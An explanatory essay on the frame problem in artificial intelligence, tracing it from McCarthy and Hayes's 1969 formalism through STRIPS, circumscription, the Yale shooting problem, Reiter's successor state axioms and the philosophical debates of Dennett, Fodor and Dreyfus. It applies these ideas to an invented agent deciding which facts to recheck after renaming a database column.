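# The Frame Problem and Deciding What an Agent Should Recheck After Acting

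## What is the frame problem, and what has it to do with rechecking?

The frame problem is a difficulty in artificial intelligence about describing change. An action alters a few things and leaves nearly everything else as it was, and a system that reasons in formal logic needs a way to state both. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the problem in 1969. About a decade later, philosophers of mind borrowed the name for the wider question of how any agent with many beliefs keeps them accurate while it acts, and people have confused the two uses ever since. The wider question matters for rechecking because an agent that has changed something in the world cannot look at everything again, so it needs a way to choose which facts to check.

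### The problem of 1969

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a course of action will reach its goal. The proof needs a description of the world. Their basic notion was the situation, the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe a situation in full, so in practice one states some facts about it and deduces others. For an agent with a limited environment, the *state* is everything true of that environment at one moment.

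A *fluent* is a fact that can change over time, such as where a cup is or what a database column is called. Formally, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. An *action* takes the world from one state to another. McCarthy and Hayes wrote result(p, σ, s) for the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s. They used this notation to describe the effects of actions. In one of their formulae, if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from the person opening it with that key.

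McCarthy and Hayes ran into the problem when they tried to prove that a person could have a telephone conversation by looking up someone's number in the phone book and dialling it. They assumed that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, and that the other person is listed and at home. They also assumed that looking up a listed number makes the caller know it, and that dialling the number of a person who is at home leads to a conversation. These premises don't prove that the conversation will happen. The rule for dialling applies only if the caller has a telephone and the other person is at home *after* the number is looked up, but the premises establish both facts only *before* it. Nothing in the formulae rules out the caller losing the telephone by looking up the number. McCarthy and Hayes completed the proof by adding to the rule for looking up a number that people stay where they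 are and keep what they have, and they called these additions "quite ad hoc".

A simpler case, which has become the usual one for teaching, comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. It has two actions, painting and moving, and one formula for the effect of each:

- If someone paints object x in colour c, then x has colour c afterwards.
- If someone moves object x to place p, then x is at p afterwards.

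Object A is red and is in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would say that there is now a blue object in the garden, but the two formulae imply only that A is in the garden. The first formula implies that A is blue immediately after the painting. The move then produces a new state, and the only formula that mentions moving is about position. Both formulae are true in a world where moving A turns it green, and a conclusion follows logically only if it holds in every world where the premises are true. So nobody can derive from the formulae that A is still blue, or that its colour has changed.

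The obvious repair is to add what the formulae left out. A *frame axiom* is a formula saying that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged, and here there are two to write:

- If x has colour c and someone moves it, then x still has colour c afterwards.
- If x is at place p and someone paints it, then x is still at p afterwards.

With these axioms we can prove that A is blue in the garden, because A is blue after the painting and moving preserves colour. This proof doesn't need the axiom that painting preserves position, because the move determines where A ends up. But if A were moved to the garden first and then painted, we would need that axiom to prove that it was still there.

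### Why the axioms multiply

Two actions and two fluents make four action-fluent pairs, of which two are effects and two need frame axioms. In general, M actions and N fluents make M × N pairs. If each action changes k fluents, M × k pairs are effects and the other M × (N − k) need frame axioms. Since k is small for most actions, the number of frame axioms is close to M × N. With 50 actions, 1,000 fluents and three changes per action, the effects take 150 formulae and the non-effects take 49,850. Adding one more action requires another 997 frame axioms, one for each fluent it leaves unchanged.

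The list of frame axioms is hard to shorten. *Cognitive Wheels*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives the example of a blue block. The system needs one axiom for the block staying blue when it is moved onto another block, a nearly identical one for when it is picked up, another for when it is given to someone, and so on for every type of action. A single law that whatever is blue stays blue cannot replace them, because it is false once the system includes painting things red. Dennett notes that an early version of Shakey, a robot built at the research institute SRI, could use an exhaustive set of frame axioms because its surroundings were so sterile that there were very few aspects to consider.

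Frame axioms can also be wrong. An axiom may state that moving an object does not change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. Classical logic handles such exceptions badly because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If the axiom implies that A is still blue, learning about the paint cannot remove that conclusion. People seem to rely instead on a default with open-ended exceptions: a fact stays as it was unless something is known to change it. This is the *persistence assumption*, which much of the literature calls the common-sense law of inertia. McCarthy and Hayes had already sketched a version, in which one lists the fluents an action changes and presumes that the others stay the same. Logicians worked into the 1990s to make the assumption precise and developed several workable methods. One uses successor state axioms, each of which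 gives everything that can change a particular fluent in a single formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

### Three questions under one name

That verdict applies to only part of what people mean by the term. Chow (2013) treats the frame problem as a family of closely related problems and describes six forms of it. An agent that has to act faces three distinct questions, which concern representing, updating and rechecking.

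The frame problem, as posed in 1969, is about representation, specifically how a description of actions can convey what does not change without a line for every case. A designer faces this question on paper, before the agent has acted.

After an agent acts, it has to update its stored beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a tea-cup from a cupboard. Its database holds the cup's location, the room's temperature, the date and the colour of the tea-pot, among many other things. The cup's location needs changing and the temperature does not. But if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. This is an *indirect effect*, a change that follows from the action's direct effect. A robot with few beliefs could check and correct its whole database after each action. A robot with anything like a person's stock of beliefs could not finish making the tea if it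 did this every time it turned a motor. In 1987 the AI researcher Drew McDermott separated this computational question from the logical one. He gave the name "sleeping dog" strategy to the usual way of coping, which is to update the entries for what is known to have changed and leave the rest alone. In the tea-cup example, this would leave the spoon's old, now false, location in the database.

A robot could do all of that reasoning with its cameras switched off. To *recheck* is to observe a fact again after an action, as opposed to reasoning about it. McCarthy and Hayes give a small example of observation in their paper, though not where they discuss the frame problem. It is a strategy for getting home in which one walks 17 blocks south, turns right, and keeps walking until one comes to Chestnut Street. They write it as a program with one loop that counts blocks and another that reads the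 street sign after every block. Proving beforehand that this works requires, among other premises, that the sign will read "Chestnut Street" at the right place. When the program runs, it can get the block count from the computer's memory, but getting the sign's value requires "an action, of observation". Looking therefore takes a step of its own, which competes with the other steps the agent could take. In this program, the designer decided in advance that the walker would read the sign after every block and look at nothing else.

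A system can be good at one of these without being good at the others. Suppose a robot has a compact set of axioms which imply that moving an object doesn't change its colour. If it lowers a red block into a pot of paint, it will conclude by valid reasoning that the block is still red, and only looking at the block would correct the error. A robot that inspects its entire surroundings after each action needs no frame axioms to know their current state, but it couldn't plan two moves ahead, because it can't inspect states that don't exist yet. An agent therefore needs both the persistence assumption and some observation, and the hard part is deciding when to stop relying on the assumption and look.

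The frame problem is easily confused with another difficulty, which McCarthy later called the qualification problem. McCarthy and Hayes list seven ways in which the telephone call might fail even if the premises hold: the page may be missing from the phone book, someone may have inked out the number, the phone system may be out of order, and so on. Such a list can be extended forever. The qualification problem is about whether an action achieves its purpose, whereas the frame problem is about everything else the action does or does not change. An agent that dials, hears a voice and concludes that the call went through has checked only the fact it set out to change. It has learned almost nothing about *side effects*, the changes an action makes beyond the one the agent intended.

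### From non-effects to beliefs

The frame problem began as a question about writing axioms and became one about what an agent should look at. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the first significant mention of it by a philosopher to Dennett in 1978. Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can update them when it acts so that they remain "roughly faithful to the world". His puzzle drops the formal language of the 1969 version and its special interest in non-effects. It adds the requirement that beliefs agree with the world, which no set of axioms can meet by itself. The word "roughly" matters because a store of beliefs, unlike a proof, can be good enough with some errors in it. One may then ask which errors an agent can tolerate.

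In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor described the frame problem as a problem of selection. Taking the position of someone building a robot, he asked how its program determines "which beliefs the robot ought to re-evaluate" once it has embarked on a course of action. Re-evaluating is broader than rechecking because it includes inference as well as looking. If the robot knows that a spoon was in a cup and that the cup has moved, it can infer that the spoon has moved too. Rechecking becomes relevant when inference can't settle the question. If the robot never recorded whether there was a spoon in the cup, it must either look or take a chance.

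Dennett more or less concedes, with apologies to McCarthy and Hayes, that this is a different problem that has taken over a technical term. He defends the wider use on the grounds that the narrow problem arises only for certain strategies of dealing with a broader one, planning in real time, which Hayes had called "the whole pudding". If solving the narrow problem only moves the difficulty to another part of the broad one, he argues, the name should go to the difficulty that remains. His argument seems right for rechecking. The persistence assumption lets an agent keep believing a fact unless it knows that something has changed it. It does not explain how the agent learns what has changed, and the agent needs a way to learn this when it has just acted and is deciding whether to look. Fodor later argued that nothing fixes in advance what might turn out to be relevant, which would make it very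 hard to select what to recheck.

Dennett also suggests that if clever people seldom trap themselves, the reason may be less that they plan well than that they make up for sloppy planning with remembered lore and "frequent progress checks". People moving a piano, for example, may walk through the whole operation beforehand and still meet an obstacle that was perfectly foreseeable. He gives no data for the suggestion, but it is hard to dispute. Checking still takes judgement because, as he adds, one has to recognise an impending problem as such. His other example is the *Sphex* wasp, which checks a great deal but always checks the same thing, repeating its inspection of its burrow until it drops.

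An agent's beliefs can also go out of date because of changes it didn't make. A colleague may edit the same file, or a scheduled job may run. In McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 formalism, one person acts and the result follows, but they acknowledged that the formalism would have to allow for many processes happening at once. The frame problem concerns changes that come from the agent's own action. These are easier to look for in one respect, because the agent knows what it did and when, and can start from there.

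### A renamed column

An invented example will serve to make the choice concrete. A shop keeps its customers in a database table, and the table has a column called "email". A software agent with access to the shop's systems renames that column to "email_address". At the moment of renaming, the agent holds ten facts about its environment, every one of them a fluent:

1. the name of the column
2. the condition of the signup form
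3. the condition of the customer list
4. the condition of the nightly export, which writes a file
5. the condition of the newsletter script, which reads the export's file
6. the condition of the orders report
7. the condition of the backups
8. the condition of the web server
9. the amount of free disk space
10. the state of the invoice numbering

Suppose that everything was in order beforehand. The agent meant to change the column's name, so it can correct that entry right away or read the name back from the database to confirm that the command worked. Either way, it has dealt with one fact out of ten.

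The formula for the effect of renaming a column mentions only the column's name, so it leaves the other nine facts undetermined, like the colour of the object in the garden. Nine frame axioms would settle them, and the persistence assumption would do so much more briefly. With either method, the agent would go on believing that the signup form works and that the invoice numbers are in order, but whether both beliefs are still true depends on the shop. Checking all nine facts would merely be tedious, but a business of any size has thousands of them, and an agent working there may make hundreds of changes a day. The newsletter script is an awkward case because, as far as the agent knows, it never touches the customers table. If the renaming has affected the script, it did so through the export's file.

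Which of the nine should the agent look at?

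## How can a system say what an action leaves alone without listing everything?

If the shop's agent could work out which of the nine facts survive the renaming, it would not need to check any of them. Frame axioms would let it do this, but someone would have to write one for nearly every pair of action and fluent. From 1970 onwards, researchers in logic-based AI looked for something shorter. Their solutions describe only what an action changes and leave the rest to a general rule. Some put that rule in the program that updates the database, some in the logic itself, and others in the way the designer writes the axioms.

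### Add lists and delete lists

The oldest solution takes the frame problem out of the logic altogether. STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, was a planning program for a robot that moves around and pushes boxes. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described its design in a technical note, a year before the published paper, Fikes and Nilsson's *STRIPS* (1971). The program holds a world model, a set of logical statements about such things as where the robot and the objects are. For each action the designer supplies a precondition, which must follow from the model before the action can apply, and two lists. The *delete list* contains statements the program can no longer rely on after the action, and the *add list* contains statements the action makes true. For pushing an object u from place x to place y, the entries are:

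- Precondition: u is at x, and the robot is at x.
- Delete list: u is at x; the robot is at x.
- Add list: u is at y; the robot is at y.

To compute the model after an action, the program copies the old model, removes what is on the delete list and inserts what is on the add list. In an example from Nilsson and Fikes, the robot starts at place a, object B at b and object C at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere but c. The robot goes to c, pushes C to b, and then pushes B from b to k. B stays at b during the first two steps. The program needs no formula for this, because the statement about B's position remains in the model.

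Nilsson and Fikes were reacting to an earlier system by Cordell Green, which treated planning as one large proof and needed frame axioms. Each time the robot moved, Green's system might have had to prove that B was still in place before using B's position. STRIPS uses theorem proving only for questions about a single world model, such as whether it satisfies a precondition. A separate copying procedure, outside the logic, implements the persistence assumption by producing each new model from the previous one.

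Nilsson and Fikes noticed a weakness in copying. Suppose the program has worked out from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and has stored that conclusion. If the robot then pushes one box away, the delete list for pushing removes the box's old position but not the stored conclusion, so the boxes would still count as neighbours. Nilsson and Fikes therefore divide statements into primitive ones, such as positions, and derived ones. Delete lists need to cover only the primitive statements. The program stores each derived statement with the primitive statements it depends on, and uses it only if all of them are still in the model. This is an early *dependency record*, a stored note that one fact relies on another. The program can keep this record because it made the derivation itself.

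Deleting a statement is also weaker than denying it. If an action deletes a statement and adds nothing in its place, the model leaves open whether the statement is true. Nilsson and Fikes put a statement on the delete list if it becomes false "or at least we cannot be sure" that it is still true, and they accept that their rules will sometimes delete statements unnecessarily. A designer could therefore use the delete list for facts that an action *might* have changed. The program could not then use such a fact as a precondition until something established it again.

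### Minimising change

A copying procedure works forwards from a known starting point, so it doesn't help answer questions such as what must have happened earlier for things to look as they do now. Logicians wanted the persistence assumption to be a premise that they could combine with others to reason in any direction. Since the assumption has open-ended exceptions, they needed a non-monotonic logic.

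McCarthy proposed a single general axiom that a fact that holds before an event also holds after it, unless the fact is *abnormal* with respect to that event. The effect axioms state which facts are abnormal with respect to which events. To rule out further abnormalities, he used *circumscription*, which adds to a set of premises the assumption that a chosen predicate applies to as little as possible. A *model* is a world where all the premises are true. With abnormality circumscribed, a conclusion has to hold only in the *minimal* models, not in all of them. A model is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own.

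Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a very short story, now called the Yale shooting problem after their university. Their victim is an unnamed person, whom later retellings turned into a turkey called Fred. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. There are four axioms:

1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
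3. If the gun is loaded and someone shoots, then Fred's being alive is abnormal with respect to the shooting, and he is dead afterwards.
4. Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event persists through it.

No axiom connects waiting with anything, so one expects the gun to stay loaded and Fred to die. But the axioms have two minimal models:

| | Start | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Only abnormality |
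|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead turkey | alive | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | being alive, at the shooting |
| Unloaded gun | alive | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | being loaded, at the waiting |

In the second model the gun becomes unloaded while the shooter waits, and the shot does nothing. Minimising abnormality doesn't rule this out, even though nothing in the axioms makes waiting abnormal, because every model must contain some abnormality. The gun is loaded after the loading. If it stays loaded, the shooting brings an abnormality, and if it doesn't, the waiting does. Each model has exactly one abnormality and neither contains the other's, so both are minimal. Only what is true in both follows from the axioms, so we can conclude only that Fred is alive or dead after the shot.

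Hanks and McDermott traced the problem to the order in which one assumes that things are normal. Reasoning forwards in time, one assumes that waiting leaves the gun loaded and must conclude that the shot kills Fred. But one can equally reason backwards, assume that Fred survived the shot, and conclude that the gun was no longer loaded. They got the same result in two other non-monotonic logics and with a different notation for time, so the problem was not specific to circumscription.

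Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz were already working on repairs. Shoham preferred models in which abnormalities come as late as possible, which he called chronologically minimal models. This preference selects the model in which the turkey dies, because the shooting comes after the waiting. It gives logic the forward direction that STRIPS has by construction. Lifschitz extended circumscription so that one can specify the order in which to minimise. Hanks and McDermott thought that such repairs gave up the original hope of a simple addition to logic that would work for any problem, because one now had to know the right answer first and then find a criterion that yielded it. They also pointed out that chronological order is not always the right criterion. If several years had passed between the waiting and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. In the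 story, nothing of interest is supposed to happen during the wait, but real waiting is seldom like that, and a rule that keeps a fact until something contradicts it doesn't make the fact less certain over time.

### One axiom for each fluent

The raymond Reiter solution avoids minimisation when the system reasons, because the designer does the equivalent work beforehand. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered what his subtitle calls "a simple solution (sometimes)". Its central device is the *successor state axiom*, a formula that gives, for one fluent, the exact conditions under which it holds after any action. The colour of an object shows how to derive one. Write do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The effect formula from the painting example becomes:

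Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) if a = Paint(x, c)

This covers how x comes to have colour c. The designer also needs the ways in which x can stop having it. If an object has only one colour at a time, then painting x any other colour d will do that:

not Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) if a = Paint(x, d) for some d other than c

Next comes the step that does the work. The designer assumes that the two formulae cover *every* way in which colour can change. Then x can have colour c after an action only if the action painted it c, or if x had colour c already and the action didn't paint it something else. So the two formulae combine into one:

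Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) if and only if a = Paint(x, c), or [Colour(x, c, s) and there is no d other than c with a = Paint(x, d)]

The axiom gives the right answer for the blue object in the garden. After the painting, A is blue. The next action, Move(A, Garden), is not a painting, so by the second half of the formula A is still blue. The only extra premise is that moving and painting are different actions. An axiom of this kind also gives the right answer in the Yale shooting story. Nothing in the story unloads a gun, so under the axiom for "loaded", a gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it or it was loaded before. The gun therefore stays loaded during the wait, and Fred dies in every model.

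Suppose a domain has 20 actions and 50 fluents, and each action changes two fluents. Of the 1,000 action-fluent pairs, 40 are effects and 960 need frame axioms. If the fluents are true-or-false statements and the designer writes separate axioms for staying true and staying false, there are nearly 2,000 frame axioms. Reiter's method instead needs 50 successor state axioms, one per fluent, which also cover the 40 effects. Both methods need 20 more axioms stating when each action is possible, so the totals are 70 for Reiter's method and at least 1,020 for the method that uses frame axioms. Reiter's method also needs premises stating that no two actions are the same, 190 if every pair is written out, but a program can generate those. Adding an action that changes two fluents means adding a clause to two successor state axioms and leaving the other 48 unchanged, whereas the older method would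 need 48 new frame axioms.

Fewer axioms don't necessarily mean less computation. Thielscher's *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (1999) separates the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from an inferential one, which they don't. If an agent takes ten actions in the domain above and needs the full state afterwards, it has to apply 50 axioms ten times, although at most 20 changes have occurred. Thielscher instead uses state update axioms, which describe the difference an action makes to the whole state, so the agent doesn't have to process unchanged facts one at a time. An agent that needs only one fluent can also use Reiter's axioms backwards, working out what must have been true before the last action, then before the one before that, and reaching the start in ten steps.

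Because a successor state axiom contains "if and only if", it can also be used to explain a change. If an object's colour has changed, somebody painted it. The approach of listing the possible explanations of a change in axioms is called explanation closure. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, a paper that defends this approach, treats Reiter's method as an elegant extension of it that focuses on cases where the known effect axioms characterise all the changes. That condition is easy to satisfy for painting and moving.

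### Indirect effects

Suppose someone moves a tea-cup with a spoon in it from the cupboard to the table. If the axiom for position allows an object to change place only when somebody moves it, the system will validly infer that the spoon is still in the cupboard, because the action's description includes only the cup. AI researchers call this difficulty the ramification problem.

One natural idea is to add a *state constraint*, a formula that must hold in every state. Here it would be that if x is in y, then x is wherever y is. Before the robot acts, the spoon is in the cup and both are in the cupboard. The robot moves the cup to the table. The constraint would now fail if nothing else changed, so something else must change, and the persistence assumption asks for as little change as possible. There are two ways to satisfy it with one further change:

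- The spoon is now on the table, still in the cup.
- The spoon is still in the cupboard, and is no longer in the cup.

When an agent carries a cup with a spoon in it, we expect the spoon to move too. But the constraint "if the spoon is in the cup, it is where the cup is" would also be satisfied if the spoon stayed behind and was no longer in the cup. The constraint is logically equivalent to "if the spoon is not where the cup is, it is not in the cup", so it rules out a combination of facts without specifying which fact should change.

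It wouldn't help to always preserve containment. Suppose the robot takes the spoon out of the cup and puts it on the table. To satisfy the same constraint, the system should now conclude that the spoon is no longer in the cup. If it preserved containment, it would have to conclude that the cup moved to the table too. The right choice depends on what the robot did, which a constraint on single states leaves out. Another example from this literature is a suitcase that springs open whenever both of its latches are up. If one latch is up and somebody lifts the other, the suitcase may open or, with the same amount of change, the first latch may snap down.

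*Causal rules* add the direction that constraints lack. One rule for the spoon is that moving a container causes whatever is in it to move to the same place. Another is that moving an object by itself causes it to leave its container. A causal rule cannot run in reverse, so the spoon's staying behind does not cause it to be out of the cup. If the system also requires every change to be caused by the action or a rule, nothing can cause the spoon to drop out of the cup, which rules out the mistaken alternative.

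A designer can then incorporate the rules into successor state axioms. The axiom for position now has an additional clause for containers. An object is at place p after an action if the action moved it or its container there, or if it was already at p and the action moved neither elsewhere. If the cup stands on a tray, the clause must also cover the tray. STRIPS's division into primitive and derived statements gives the same result more simply in this case. If the robot stores only where the cup is and that the spoon is in it, and derives the spoon's position when needed, no separate entry for the spoon's position can go out of date.

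Both methods depend on someone having recorded the connection. For the renamed column, a suitable causal rule might be that a form reading a column by name stops working when no column has that name. The rule is true, but the agent can't use it unless it also knows that the signup form reads "email".

### What the agent knows

An agent may not know everything that the formulae so far describe. Scherl and Levesque added knowledge to Reiter's framework, first in a short conference paper, *The Frame Problem And Knowledge-Producing Actions* (1993), and then in *Knowledge, Action, and the Frame Problem* (2003). The 1993 paper builds on Robert Moore's idea that an agent's knowledge consists of a set of situations, each of which might, for all the agent knows, be the actual one. The agent knows a fact if it holds in all of these situations. The set can change over time, so Scherl and Levesque treat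 it as a fluent and give it its own successor state axiom, with different clauses for two kinds of action.

An ordinary action, such as moving the cup, updates every candidate as if the agent had performed the action there. Suppose the robot knows that the cup is in the cupboard but not whether the cup has a spoon in it, so there is a spoon in the cup in some candidates and not in others. After the robot moves the cup to the table, the cup is on the table in every candidate, so the robot knows where it is. The spoon is on the table in only some candidates, so the robot doesn't know whether it has moved a spoon, and it can work out that it doesn't know.

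A sensing action leaves the world as it was and changes only what the agent knows, by removing candidates. Scherl and Levesque's example is a robot that senses whether an object of a particular shape is within its grasp. With the cup, the robot looks inside, sees a spoon, and discards every candidate without one. The agent then needs no separate rule for memory. It still knows after an action what it knew before, unless the action changes something relevant.

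On this account, an agent should recheck exactly what it needs and no longer knows. Anything it already knows holds in all the candidates, so checking it removes none of them and the agent learns nothing. Oddly, such an agent would never read a column's name back from the database to see whether the renaming had worked, because it would already know that it had.

In Scherl and Levesque's framework, the same axioms govern the actual world and every state the agent considers possible, so an agent may not know which state it is in, but it is never wrong about what its actions do. Critics asked for a distinction between an action's actual effects and what the robot knows about them. They described a robot that can see a door and press a button but does not know that the button opens the door, a case the framework cannot represent.

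### When the list of effects is incomplete

All of these methods share an idealisation, the *completeness assumption*, that the system has a full list of what can change each fact. A STRIPS program needs delete lists that omit nothing, and circumscription treats any abnormality that the axioms don't require as absent. The designer of a successor state axiom explicitly assumes that the effect formulae cover every way a fluent can change, and causal rules extend the list of ways without removing the assumption. The list may omit events that the agent didn't cause. In teaching slides on the situation calculus, Brachman and Levesque (2005) note the limitation that it allows only known actions, with "no hidden exogenous actions, no unnamed events". The list may also omit effects of the agent's own actions. Software designers face this second problem too when they write a frame condition, the part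 of a specification that limits what an operation may change.

As an example of the second kind of omission, suppose the shop's signup form does read the column by its old name, so the renaming has broken it. According to the agent's axiom, the form works after an action if the action repairs it, or if it worked before and the action neither switched it off nor shut down the web server. The axiom doesn't include renaming a column among the actions that can stop the form working, so the agent reasons validly to the false conclusion that the form still works.

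According to the axiom, each later action leaves the form alone, so even after a hundred of them the agent still derives the false belief, with the same standing as its true ones. Anything it infers from that belief is suspect too. If its next task is to send out an advertisement that links to the form, it can prove that the advertisement will bring in new customers, and its plan will include no step to mend the form. With effect formulae alone and no persistence assumption, the agent would have had no belief about whether the form still worked. It would have been nearly useless as a planner, but it would not have relied on a broken form.

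An omission from the axiom also makes the agent misdiagnose failures. Suppose a customer complains and the agent accepts that the form is broken. Under the axiom, a working form breaks only when somebody switches it off or shuts down the web server, so the agent will look for one of those events and rule out its own renaming, which is the actual cause. Adding the premise that the renaming broke the form doesn't correct the theory, because it contradicts the axiom, which implies that the form survived. Someone has to rewrite the axiom itself.

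Looking at the form would expose the mistake, but Scherl and Levesque's agent could not use what it saw to correct itself. The form works in every situation the agent considers possible, so the observation would rule them all out. With no situations left, every statement trivially holds in all of them, and the agent would count as knowing everything, including that the form works. Later researchers generalised sensing so that an agent can hold inaccurate beliefs and correct them. That helps once the agent has looked, but an agent that trusts its axioms has no reason to look, because it believes it already knows the answer.

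A description that lists too many effects does less harm than one that lists too few. If the delete list for renaming a column included "the signup form works", with nothing on the add list to replace it, the agent would have to check the form before relying on it. If the form still worked, the mistake would have led to one unnecessary check. But to guard against every possible omission, a designer would have to put all nine facts on the delete list, and the agent would again have to inspect the whole shop after every change.

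## Can the consequences worth considering be bounded at all?

The shop's agent can't look at everything after each change, and it can't assume its list of effects is complete. It needs a way to tell which consequences of an action deserve attention and when it has considered enough of them. In the 1980s, philosophers and AI researchers argued about whether this was possible. Much of their argument was about reasoning rather than observation, but it also applies to checking, because an agent has to think of a fact before it can decide to check it. A reply to the sceptics may give an agent a way to tell when to stop checking, or it may show only that the agent has to stop at some point, which is much easier to show.

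### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) opens with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key and pulls out the wagon holding the battery before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had stored that fact but never inferred that moving the wagon would also move the bomb.

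This is the same mistake as the spoon in the tea-cup, and a causal rule about things on wagons would fix it. The designers want a more general fix, so their second robot, R1D1, deduces both the intended effects and the side effects of its actions. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 starts proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. Both conclusions are true, but logic alone gives R1D1 no reason to consider the bomb before the walls.

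The designers then give the third robot, R2D1, a method for labelling implications as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb goes off while R2D1 sits outside the room, putting thousands of irrelevant implications on a list of things to ignore. R2D1 has to derive an implication before it can label it, so it does all of R1D1's work plus the labelling. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who makes the same point about logical systems in general. Every axiom permits further theorems, so axioms about relevance leave the unwanted theorems in place and add statements about how irrelevant they are. Dennett concludes that a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows without first going through it.

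More knowledge wouldn't help R1D1. Dennett imagines that it has the exact probability of every effect it could detect. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to pick out the belief about the bomb from all the others in time. The signup form in the previous section went wrong because the agent's axioms left out an effect, but R1D1 fails even though its knowledge leaves out none.

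An agent that checks by looking can fail in the same three ways. It may know that the signup form reads the "email" column but never connect this with the renaming. It may test the disk space and the invoice numbering while customers are failing to sign up. Or it may spend the afternoon deciding which of the shop's systems it needn't test. R1 could discover the bomb by glancing at the wagon, but only if it thought to look.

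### Hamlet's problem

Fodor described the frame problem in 1987 as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", seen from an engineer's point of view. An agent can safely rely on the persistence assumption only after it has dealt with everything its action changed, which raises the question of how it would know that it had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this question as the one that remains after someone finds a fast way to update a database.

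Fodor objected to the idea that the agent could consider only what is relevant to its action, because anything could be relevant. He compared working out the consequences of an action to confirming a scientific theory, where nobody can say in advance which facts will matter. Whether today is the last day of the month seems unrelated to the name of a column, but it matters if the shop has a script that runs only on that day and reads the column. Fodor called a process that may need information from any source "informationally unencapsulated", and he thought that all the processes by which people settle their beliefs are like this. He saw this as a fundamental barrier to explaining them as computations.

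A process with access to everything can still be fast, although Fodor could be read as denying this. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a search engine, which takes a fraction of a second to find every page, among billions, that mentions both bananas and mandolins. Its speed doesn't explain how anyone could work out that bananas and mandolins were the things to search for. Similarly, the shop's agent can search every script for the word "email" almost at once, but it first has to realise that scripts refer to columns by name. Even then, the search may miss the newsletter script, which may not mention the column.

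Fodor's premise is only about what *could* be relevant, so I think it proves less than he wanted. It means an agent can't be certain it has considered enough, but the agent may still be able to bet well, since the date could matter to a renaming and still be far less likely to matter than the signup form. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that Fodor sets the standard too high by using what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. Human common sense achieves much less, Pinker argues, so the gap between minds and computational models may be an illusion. He seems right about the standard. But R1D1 had every probability it could use and still didn't get to the bomb, so an agent that bets on likely consequences also needs a way to consider the likely ones first.

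### Fridgeons

People usually defend the persistence assumption by saying that most things don't change when somebody acts. Fodor challenged this too, pointing out that some actions, such as detonating a bomb, change a great deal. His more interesting objection is that "most things" has no definite meaning until someone says which properties count. He defined a particle as a *fridgeon* at a given time if and only if his fridge is on at that time. When he switches it off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so this small action changes an astronomical number of facts.

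We can do the same to the shop. Call a thing "emailish" if the customers table currently has a column named "email". The agent's ten facts concern ten things, from the column itself to the invoice numbering, and we can now add ten more facts, that each of these things is emailish. Renaming the column makes all ten new facts false, along with the old fact about the column's name. The agent could be sure of only one change among its original ten facts, but now at least eleven of the twenty change, so it is no longer true that most facts stay the same.

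This doesn't add to the work of checking. One look at the column's name settles all ten emailish facts, and a logician can describe what the fridge does to fridgeons in a single short formula. Fodor's objection is that an agent can't argue that a fact has probably survived an action because most facts do, unless somebody has already chosen a suitable stock of properties. The Encyclopedia compares this difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Before some future time t, "grue" applies only to green things, and after t only to blue ones. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green".

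Whether the signup form works depends on more than the form, since somebody can break it by renaming a column elsewhere. So fridgeons can't be excluded merely because being a fridgeon depends on something outside the particle. The difference is that the shop needs the form to work and has no use for knowing what is emailish. If that is the reason for keeping one property and dropping the other, then which properties matter depends on the agent's purposes, and those vary from task to task.

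### The regress of contexts

Suppose again that a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. If it is making tea, the relevant change is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant change is that the shelf under the cup is now uncovered. A designer might write rules saying which facts are relevant in which context, but Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, argued that the system would then have to recognise which context it is in. It can do so only from features of the situation, and which features to use depends on a broader context, which it must also recognise. Dreyfus concluded that "the AI worker is faced with a regress of contexts".

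Suppose the shop's agent has renamed a database column. If the database is a test copy, nothing depends on the column and the agent can stop checking. If it is the live database, the agent should check the signup form. The server's name, "test-2", suggests a test copy, but names are good evidence only if the shop keeps them up to date, and this shop may have started using an old test server for live orders last spring. The agent can check that too, but it will then be relying on whatever record it consults.

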